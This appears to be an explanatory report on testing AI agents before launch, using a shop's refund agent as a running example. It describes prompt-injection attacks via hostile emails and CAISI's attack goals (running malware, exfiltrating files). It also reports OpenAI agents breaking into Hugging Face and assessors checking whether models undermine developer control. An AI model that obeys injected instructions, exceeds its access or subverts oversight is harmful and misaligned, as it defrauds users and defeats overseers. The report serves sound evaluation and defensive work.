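Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

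Most models handled simulated tool faults well, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request without changing its meaning. The shop should test several phrasings of the same complaint, because repeating one wording 100 times wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but many still couldn't tell which tasks they had got wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was little better than chance at separating correct results from wrong ones. A shop that plans to send only the agent's least confident decisions to staff should test whether those are the decisions it gets wrong. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

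Reliability needs its own measurement as long as agents make mistakes, because consistency affects which precautions will work. If an agent fails only on orders with gift cards, the shop can send those orders to staff, but it can't do this if the failures are random. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be consistent, but current agents are far from perfect.

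Their study has important limits. It used only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and did not include attacks. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words where possible, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than those tested.

### Attackers don't choose at random

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to cases like those in the test. If the shop draws 300 complaints at random from last month's inbox, the bound holds for next month's complaints only if they are similar. A sale or a faulty batch of kettles could change them.

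Hostile emails pose a bigger problem because there is no fixed population to sample from. If one tester writes 300 emails and none works, the bound applies only to the kind of emails that tester writes. An attacker searches for an email that works, and CAISI and its British partner raised their attack success rate from 11% to 81% by doing the same.

An average rate can also hide an input on which the agent fails every time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) tested three small models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem that differed only in names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem on juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when two-sevenths of the balls were blue. In examples from the other two models, single values accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors.

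Suppose the refund agent always fails on one unusual kind of order, which makes up 0.1% of complaints. There is a 74% chance that 300 random complaints include none of these orders, and the shop would then conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. That would be correct for ordinary customers, but a fraudster who discovered the fault could place such an order every time. Random sampling can estimate how often honest customers will run into a fault, but testers have to search for the fault deliberately to learn what an attacker could do with it.

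### Forecasting rare failures

Measuring very rare failures by ordinary sampling takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

They reduced the number of runs needed by testing error-prone inputs more often. Their program ran a first batch, recorded which names and numbers led to errors, and drew those values more often in the next batch. It then gave results from the oversampled cases less weight so that they didn't inflate the overall error rate. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. In a case where errors were less concentrated, it needed only about four times as many. The shop could try something similar by varying the price, age and payment method of orders. This works only for features the shop thinks to vary, and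 only if it knows the correct refund for every combination.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's replies. The method creates deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies more often, and uses them to estimate how often the original would. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 that a given query gets a harmful reply. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies, all harmless, just to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. But making the unsafe versions requires access to the model's internal activity, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have.

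Another method needs only the model's replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts by a fixed random procedure, then focus on those that lead to increasingly severe behaviour. They note that red teaming can find failures but can't measure how probable they are, because it deliberately selects prompts that cause trouble. Their method keeps track of the probabilities and sometimes needed as few as 200 tests. So far, they have used it only for replies that are far too long or repetitive. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, so they can help compare models but don't estimate how often customers would see such replies.

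OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but can't measure very rare failures. It can work without a company's private records, though. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't appeared in a test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless in one run may still have a one in 1,000 chance of producing that behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and the researchers found that it often rises in a regular way.

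Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −6.9 and −4.6, so making the set ten times larger moved the logarithm a third closer to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

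In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 queries would elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

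A factor of ten is a wide margin for a launch decision, since it could mean ten wrong payments a month instead of one. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. A customer without that access would have to run each query hundreds of times to estimate them.

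The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and the simulated attackers in the study didn't adjust their requests to the model's replies. The shop might therefore use such a forecast to estimate failures on ordinary complaints when it has 100 times as many customers, but it would be a poor guide to what one fraudster could achieve by rewriting the same email for a week.

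## Who should run the tests, and what must they put on record?

A report of 300 runs without a failure would look the same if the team had quietly thrown away 20 failed runs. Readers therefore have to consider who ran the test, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone else can check the records.

A company's development team, a separate internal team, a paid outside evaluator or a government institute can run the tests. Government institutes are unlikely to test a single shop's refund agent, but several test the models that such agents run on.

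| Tester | Access | Incentives | Knowledge of the system | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development team | complete | wants to launch on time | the most detailed | only with the employer's consent |
| Separate internal team | nearly complete, if managers allow it | cares less about the launch date, but has the same employer | good | only with the employer's consent |
| Paid outside evaluator | whatever the contract allows | wants repeat business, but also a good reputation | poor at first | whatever the contract allows |
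| Government institute | usually whatever the company agrees to | doesn't need the company's money, but does need its cooperation | poor at first, though it can compare several companies' systems | broad, apart from what it has promised to keep confidential |

### What insiders and outsiders notice

There is a good case for letting insiders run most of the tests. OpenAI's researchers could investigate why their forecast for calculator hacking was poor because they had access to the test software and the software that serves ChatGPT. An outsider with only the finished model couldn't have done that. The shop's engineers know that a colleague switched off a slow filter in March, which an outsider might never think to ask about.

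Insiders can also test earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses harm a model might do while the company is using it internally. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by querying a model.

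Some tests take more resources than most outsiders have, but outsiders can still review them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with published weights, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with the released model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories could run such an experiment, so outside assessors reviewed the methods and results instead. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final training process. The company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

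But insiders usually want the launch to happen, and they can miss weaknesses in their own arguments. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic concluded there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

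A company that launches on weak evidence and turns out to be right may well rely on the same kind of evidence next time, so an outside review can be useful even if it doesn't change the conclusion.

The shop could let its engineers explore and fix problems, then have someone who doesn't report to them run the confirmatory test. An employee from the accounts department could run it, as long as they keep the test cases the engineers haven't seen and can send the results directly to whoever decides on the launch. Paying an outside evaluator makes more sense when a failure could seriously harm people who have no say in the decision.

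### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

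Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic decides whether information belongs in a category. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

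A company can remove a great deal from an outside assessment without vetoing anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than whether a particular agent was ready to launch. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement.

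METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR included a similar note in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There it said that, apart from those marked in the report, no redactions were important to the conclusions. Readers can see from these notes that they have to take much more on trust in the November report than in the earlier one. But they still can't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

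A company can also show the full evidence to someone who will keep it confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the redacted material could help other AI developers. Byrne replied in a letter of 4 December that this didn't rule out sharing the report with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

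### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In 2025, OpenAI could effectively veto some outside reports. One contract excerpt that OpenAI published that year required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The confidentiality rules in another excerpt did not cover results from publicly released versions of a model.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced new agreements on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training.

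Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement resembles contract work. Such work may well make a model safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

These are the main terms for three of the teams:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
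| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company may redact | information in predefined categories | confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | the company decides what belongs in each category | the team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently | the team can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
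| What the team may tell readers | whether it considers a redaction justified | how redactions, or a refusal to confirm something, limit its conclusions | which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

A report with no redactions can still be incomplete if the assessors never saw the relevant evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI decides on requests for more access and must approve the staff who take part in the six-week pilot. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see evidence that the public can't.

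Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the company's agreements with assessors fall far short of that promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

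Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot involving six people. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from answering its main questions. If Apollo reports finding no sign of subversion, readers will need to know whether it had enough access to find any.

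OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessment that the company issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible if a report describes an attack that still works, but it should have an end date. If the company launches the agent before the report is published, customers can't use the report to decide whether to rely on the agent.

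### Money, friendships and authority

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Both still need the companies' permission to do this work, and an evaluator may fear losing access as much as losing a fee.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI laboratory staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for company auditors.

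Other critics ask why laboratories depend so heavily on a few small research organisations when they could hire established cybersecurity firms, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The field probably needs both, because a security firm may be better at investigating a break-in but won't necessarily know how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

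These objections are good reasons not to treat METR's access as the same as government supervision, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. Its review of the Opus 4.6 evidence was unflattering to Anthropic. Disclosing social ties helps readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

A company can undermine even a scrupulous evaluator's work by choosing which reports to publish. Hiring five evaluators and publishing only the most favourable report is no better than retrying a test and discarding the failures. To prevent this, the company can name its evaluator before the test and agree that the evaluator will publish the results, whatever they are.

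None of the terms described above lets an outside evaluator stop a launch. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can delay one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony that the committee formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information held up other models. The coalition found this encouraging, but pointed out that the public knows little about when or why the committee used this power.

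### An evidence file that a stranger can check

An evidence file contains enough information for a competent stranger to recalculate the results, look for omissions and decide whether the conclusion follows, so the shop's decision-makers shouldn't have to rely on a tester's reputation.

The closest official model is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It does not cover agent evaluations, red-teaming or the interpretation of results, but it says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

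| Item | What the file should contain | What the network's guidance asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | what the agent should be able to do, and the launch decision this would support | a definition of what the test measures, written before it starts |
| Configuration record | every part of the tested pipeline | the model, provider, code version and settings, but not an agent's permissions or memory |
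| Cases and their origin | each case, who wrote or collected it, and who had seen it | separate cases for tuning and for the final result |
| Criteria and their date | pass marks, rules for excluding runs, and proof of when the team fixed them | a plan made before the test, but no pass mark |
| Every run | full logs, including crashes, invalid runs and retries | full logs, with labels that show the purpose of each run |
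| Scoring rule | the program or judging model, its instructions and its measured error rates | the scoring settings, the judging model's logs and a comparison with human judgements |
| Attacker budget | what the attackers knew, and their attempts, time and costs | nothing, because red-teaming is out of scope |
| Deviations | every departure from the plan, the reason and the effect on the result | a record of changes during tuning and of problems found while running the test |
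| Unresolved failures | every failure that nobody has fixed, with its severity and an owner | sorting failures into types, but no list of what remains unfixed |

The network is stricter about planning than many evaluators. It recommends preregistration, which here means reviewing and approving the experiments before starting work with the model. It also recommends drafting the report of the results first, with gaps for the numbers, which forces a team to decide which results it will publish before it knows which ones look good.

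Suppose the shop's file lists 452 runs: the 400 in its plan, 40 from setting up the test, and 12 that ended when the test database crashed. The stranger would first compare this list with the payment tool's log. If the log contains activity from 460 runs, eight are missing from the file. They would then read the 12 crashed runs, because an agent that overloads a database in testing may do the same after launch.

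Checking every verdict would take too long, but an outside reviewer can detect a bad scoring rule by rereading a random sample. If 5% of the passes should have been failures, rereading 59 randomly chosen passes gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. Finding none doesn't rule out a few errors in the remaining runs, so the reviewer should also check every run that involved a large payment.

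The shop needs to prove when it set the criteria, because anyone can edit a document and change its date. It could email the plan to its auditor before the first run. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code, so the shop can keep the plan private at first and later show that it hasn't altered it.

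A hash doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A team could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal whichever suited the results. The auditor should therefore keep a numbered register of plans and ask what happened to each one.

Some of the file will be confidential, such as customers' emails or details of an attack that still works. The shop can prepare a shorter version for outsiders, as long as it marks what it removed and someone independent has seen the removed material.

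### What agent developers disclose

Few developers publish anything close to such a file. The 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no public information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself.

These figures don't show that the developers did no testing, since some may share results privately with large customers. But a shop that buys an agent can't treat unpublished tests as evidence in the agent's favour.

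Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that testing only the underlying model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reported. With better software, a weaker model could outperform a stronger one. Solaiman also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. A business that rents a closed model can't get the weights, so it should at least ask for the complete logs.

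### Secret test cases

Publishing every test case would make an evidence file easier to check, but developers could then train or tune their agents on those cases, which would make the cases unreliable for later tests.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation keeps its test data private for this reason. Developers can volunteer their models for testing, and researchers can contribute datasets, according to PYMNTS. The first tests are for models that work with both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so they won't measure whether an agent can handle refunds. NIST has also said that publishing a result doesn't mean the government approves of a product.

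Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find, because only the people who run the test can look for them. Zhu and colleagues could find the flaws in τ-bench because its tasks and scoring rule were public. A developer that gets a poor score on a secret test also can't tell whether its model failed or the answer key was wrong.

The organisation that runs the test can reduce this drawback by letting a few outsiders inspect the cases under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish the scoring program, a description of how people wrote the cases, and some examples that it won't use again. Once it retires a set of cases, it can publish the whole set. If it published a hash of the set before the test, anyone can then confirm that these were the cases it used.

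Cases can also leak during the test. If the tested model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question and could keep a copy. OpenAI says it has given some assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't store what they send. An evaluator should get such a promise in writing and still replace the cases regularly.

### What the law requires before launch

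The most specific legal rule on testing comes from the EU's AI Act. Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act leaves the provider to choose the thresholds.

High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the rule would apply if the shop sold an agent for choosing new staff.

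The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the latest amended text before relying on these dates.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code asks for evaluations that others can reproduce, that measure what they are meant to measure, and whose results hold outside the test.

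California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The law doesn't set a pass mark, and it covers the developers of the most powerful models rather than companies that build agents on them.

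### Voluntary guidance

Most official advice on testing agents isn't binding. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, and having both people and AI systems try to break an agent's controls before the organisation uses those controls.

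NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework covers agents as well as other kinds of AI, but it is still a draft. NIST accepted comments on it until 6 October 2026. Each organisation sets its own objectives, so two companies could both follow the framework but run tests of very different difficulty.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to test it before deployment. Both the framework and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, government guidance from May 2026, are voluntary.

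A contract can turn such advice into an obligation. The shop could require its supplier to provide an evidence file with every new version of an agent and to let an evaluator of the shop's choice rerun some of the tests. A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from an AI laboratory, but it may be able to get them from the company that builds the agent.

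## How should the results decide a launch?

Suppose the evidence file for the refund agent is complete and accurate. The agent paid the correct refund in 98% of ordinary complaints and resisted all 300 hostile emails, but it once promised a delivery date it had no way of knowing. Two shops could reasonably disagree about whether to launch this agent. The results show roughly how often it fails, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

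The shop should choose its limit before it sees the results. The limit could be a sum of money, such as $10,000 a year in stolen refunds, or a comparison with the shop's staff, who also misread the refund policy and fall for fraudulent emails. An agent that makes half as many costly mistakes as the staff might be an improvement, but the same fraudulent email may fool it a thousand times, whereas a second employee might catch an email that fooled the first.

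A named person should accept the risk that remains. This person needs the authority to refuse the launch, and any losses should come out of their budget. They should sign a short record of what the agent may do, its known failures, the expected loss and the date when the approval expires. The shop's owner can accept the risk of losing the shop's money, but it is harder to justify accepting risks for customers, such as leaked addresses, because the customers never agreed to them.

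Larger companies divide this responsibility. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The shop also needs a rule for missing evidence. Some evidence is always missing, so treating every gap as a failure would stop every launch. The shop can list in advance the evidence it requires and limit the launch to what its evidence covers. If nobody tested the agent on emails in German, for example, the software can send those emails to staff.

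### What a 1% success rate costs

Expected loss is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. Suppose the shop also sells espresso machines to cafés and wants the agent to pay refunds of any size without approval. Ten hostile messages arrive each day, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000:

10 × 365 × 0.01 = 36.5 hijacks a year

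36.5 × $10,000 = $365,000 a year

If the refund tool rejects any payment above $100, the same 36 or so hijacks cost at most $3,650. The cap cuts the loss by 99% without making the model harder to hijack. To get the same reduction from the model alone, the shop would have to lower the attack success rate to 0.01% and complete about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to show that it had, which is much harder than checking that the tool rejects a $101 refund.

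The 1% success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. If an attacker finds an email that works half the time, ten a day would produce about 35 hijacks in a week. The shop would lose $3,500 with the cap and $350,000 without it. The attacker would also have good reason to send more. The shop should repeat the calculation with a much higher success rate, over the time it would take to notice the theft.

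Expected loss can also hide the risk of a disaster. An agent that loses $100 about 36 times a year has the same expected loss as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $3.65 million. The shop could survive the small losses but might not survive the large one, so it needs a limit on the worst loss as well as on the average.

Some harms are hard to price. The shop can estimate what it would pay in compensation if the agent revealed a customer's address, but that amount may be far less than the harm to a customer hiding from a violent former partner. Calculating expected loss works best for frequent, modest losses that fall on the company making the decision.

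### Pass thresholds and hard blocks

A pass threshold is a minimum score an agent must reach. It is easy to set in advance and easy for an outsider to check, but somebody has to justify the number. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires thresholds for high-risk systems but does not specify them.

The shop can derive a threshold from its limit on losses. If the limit is $10,000 a year and refunds are capped at $100, the shop can tolerate 100 hijacks a year, or about 2.7% of the 3,650 hostile messages. If each hijack loses $10,000, it can tolerate only one a year, or about 0.03%. A threshold from another company's agent is therefore of little use unless the two agents have similar permissions and face similar attacks.

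The shop should compare the threshold with the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate. An agent that has resisted 100 emails has an observed rate of zero, but the upper bound is 2.95%, so the agent hasn't yet met the 2.7% threshold.

A hard block is a failure that stops a launch whatever the other scores are. The shop might treat any payment to an outside account as a hard block, so that high scores for politeness and speed can't offset theft.

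Hard blocks can discourage testing, though, because if a single failure stops the launch, a team can improve its chance of passing by running fewer tests. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000. The shop should therefore set the number of runs when it sets the rule. Hard blocks work best for harms that ordinary software can prevent, because the shop can reasonably demand that those never happen.

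### Severity by task

CAISI's tests of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent show why one success rate is a poor basis for either kind of rule. The average of 57% covered five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger a two-factor authentication code, which helps protect an account from intruders
- send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
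- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom

The malicious program attack was among the most worrying because it often worked and could lead to many other attacks. Stealing the files worked much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because the harm would be great. An agent could improve its average just by refusing to send harmless emails to strangers.

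The shop can see the effect by comparing two agents with the same average. These figures are invented:

| Attacker's goal | Loss per success | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| obtain a small voucher | $5 | 8% | 1% |
| obtain an undeserved refund | $100 | 1% | 1% |
| copy the customer database | $10,000 | 0% | 7% |
| Average success rate | | 3% | 3% |
| Average loss per attack, if all goals are equally common | | $0.47 | $234 |

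Agent B costs about 500 times as much per attack. In practice, the difference could be greater, because attackers who learn that they can reach the database won't spend two-thirds of their attempts on vouchers and refunds. The shop should set a separate limit for each serious harm.

### The ProofAgent Index

Companies that want a single number can combine several scores. Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index combines four scores out of 100. They cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its context (such as its instructions, tools and guardrails), evidence of compliance with rules, and governance, which includes who owns the agent and how they can shut it down.

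The index is a geometric mean, which with equal weights is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. Scores of 95, 90, 85 and 20 have an ordinary average of 72.5 but a geometric mean of about 62, because a very low score pulls the geometric mean down more. In Bousetouane's experiments, an agent needed 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". This agent would therefore be "ready with caveats" under the ordinary average but would fail under the geometric mean.

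A hard block overrides either kind of average by capping the final score at 64. If the lowest score in the example were 60 instead of 20, the geometric mean would be about 81, but an agent that had misused a tool would still get 64 and could not launch. The report also gives the score before the block, so engineers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

Without a hard block, the geometric mean still lets good paperwork scores offset bad behaviour. An agent with perfect scores for context, compliance and governance would need a behaviour score of only 18 to be "ready with caveats", and 53 to be "ready". The system's safety therefore depends heavily on choosing the right hard blocks.

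The evidence for the index is thin. Bousetouane, who works for the vendor, tested 12 combinations of model, setting and field of work. Each combination's index was based on 25 conversational turns with traps, and whether it passed or failed was based on ten later turns with different traps. The vendor's software supplied both sets of traps. The index ranked the passing combinations above the failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

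But the paper's table of individual results doesn't support the claim that combining the scores helped. The four combinations that passed had behaviour scores of at least 96, and the eight that failed scored about 52 or less. The behaviour score alone therefore separated the passes from the failures perfectly, although Bousetouane gives it an AUROC of only 0.80. The limit of 64 made no difference either, because every blocked combination had already scored below it. Of the three combinations rated "ready with caveats", two failed the second set of traps.

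A combined score can be convenient for tracking progress, but the person approving a launch should look at the separate scores and the unresolved failures first.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms use safety cases because tests alone can't show that a rare disaster won't happen.

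For a refund agent with a $100 cap, the conclusion might be that hostile emails will cost the shop less than $10,000 a year. The argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No email can get more than $100 out of the shop | a program requested larger and repeated refunds, and the tool rejected them | a new tool that can issue gift cards |
| Few hostile emails will get even $100 | 300 clean runs and an adaptive test | a new kind of attack |
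| Staff will notice stolen refunds within a day | a drill in which staff found invented thefts in the records | nobody checks at weekends |

Writing out the argument shows how the claims support one another. If the second claim is wrong and all ten hostile emails in a day succeed, the shop still loses only $1,000 before somebody notices. If the first claim is also wrong, the loss has no obvious limit. The shop should therefore put more effort into checking the cap than into improving its estimate of the success rate.

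A safety case can combine very different kinds of evidence, such as software tests, staff drills and attack results, but a skilful writer can make a weak case look convincing. After a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed 14 people in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on its safety case. The shop should ask someone outside the project to write the strongest argument against the launch, and should publish or file that argument with the safety case.

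The shop can use all four rules for different parts of the decision. It can use expected loss to choose thresholds, hard blocks to protect against harms it won't accept for any benefit, and the safety case to explain why the tests and limits together justify this launch.

### Options between yes and no

If the agent handles ordinary refunds well but leaks private notes, the shop can launch it without access to the notes. Removing access is usually the best response to a specific weakness, because it prevents the harm without relying on the model. The shop then has to retest the ordinary complaints, since the agent may have needed the notes to answer some of them.

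**Human approval.** The shop could require staff approval for every refund above $100. If staff caught 90% of the thefts in the $10,000 example, the expected loss would fall from $365,000 to $36,500. But they may stop reading carefully after approving 500 legitimate refunds in a row. The shop can measure this by adding a few made-up fraudulent requests and counting how many the staff reject. It should also show staff the customer's original email and the order record, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's story.

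A **staged release** widens users, permissions or autonomy step by step. The shop might start with 5% of complaints and have staff check every refund after it is made. The release needs a stopping rule before it starts, such as switching the agent off after the eighth wrong refund in the first 300 complaints. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 1% chance of triggering this rule, while one with a 5% error rate would have about a 98% chance. A single payment to an outside account should stop the agent immediately.

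The early stages provide little evidence about attacks. If ten hostile messages arrive each day and the agent receives 5% of all messages, it will get about one hostile message every two days. At that rate, it would take about 600 days to collect the 300 failed attacks needed for a 1% upper bound on the attack success rate. Serious attackers may also wait until the agent can pay larger sums. A staged release limits what the shop can lose while learning how the agent handles real customers, but it can't replace attack tests.

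Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, is harder for an agent than for most software. The shop can reinstall last week's instructions in minutes, but it can't easily recover the money the agent has sent. If an attacker has planted a false refund rule in the agent's memory, the restored version may still follow it. The shop should practise a full rollback before launch, including clearing the memory and handing the complaint queue back to staff.

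**Delay.** The shop can postpone the launch until it fixes a weakness or gathers the missing evidence. It should write down what would end the delay, because otherwise the launch may go ahead when people get tired of waiting.

### Should a passing test approve a change automatically?

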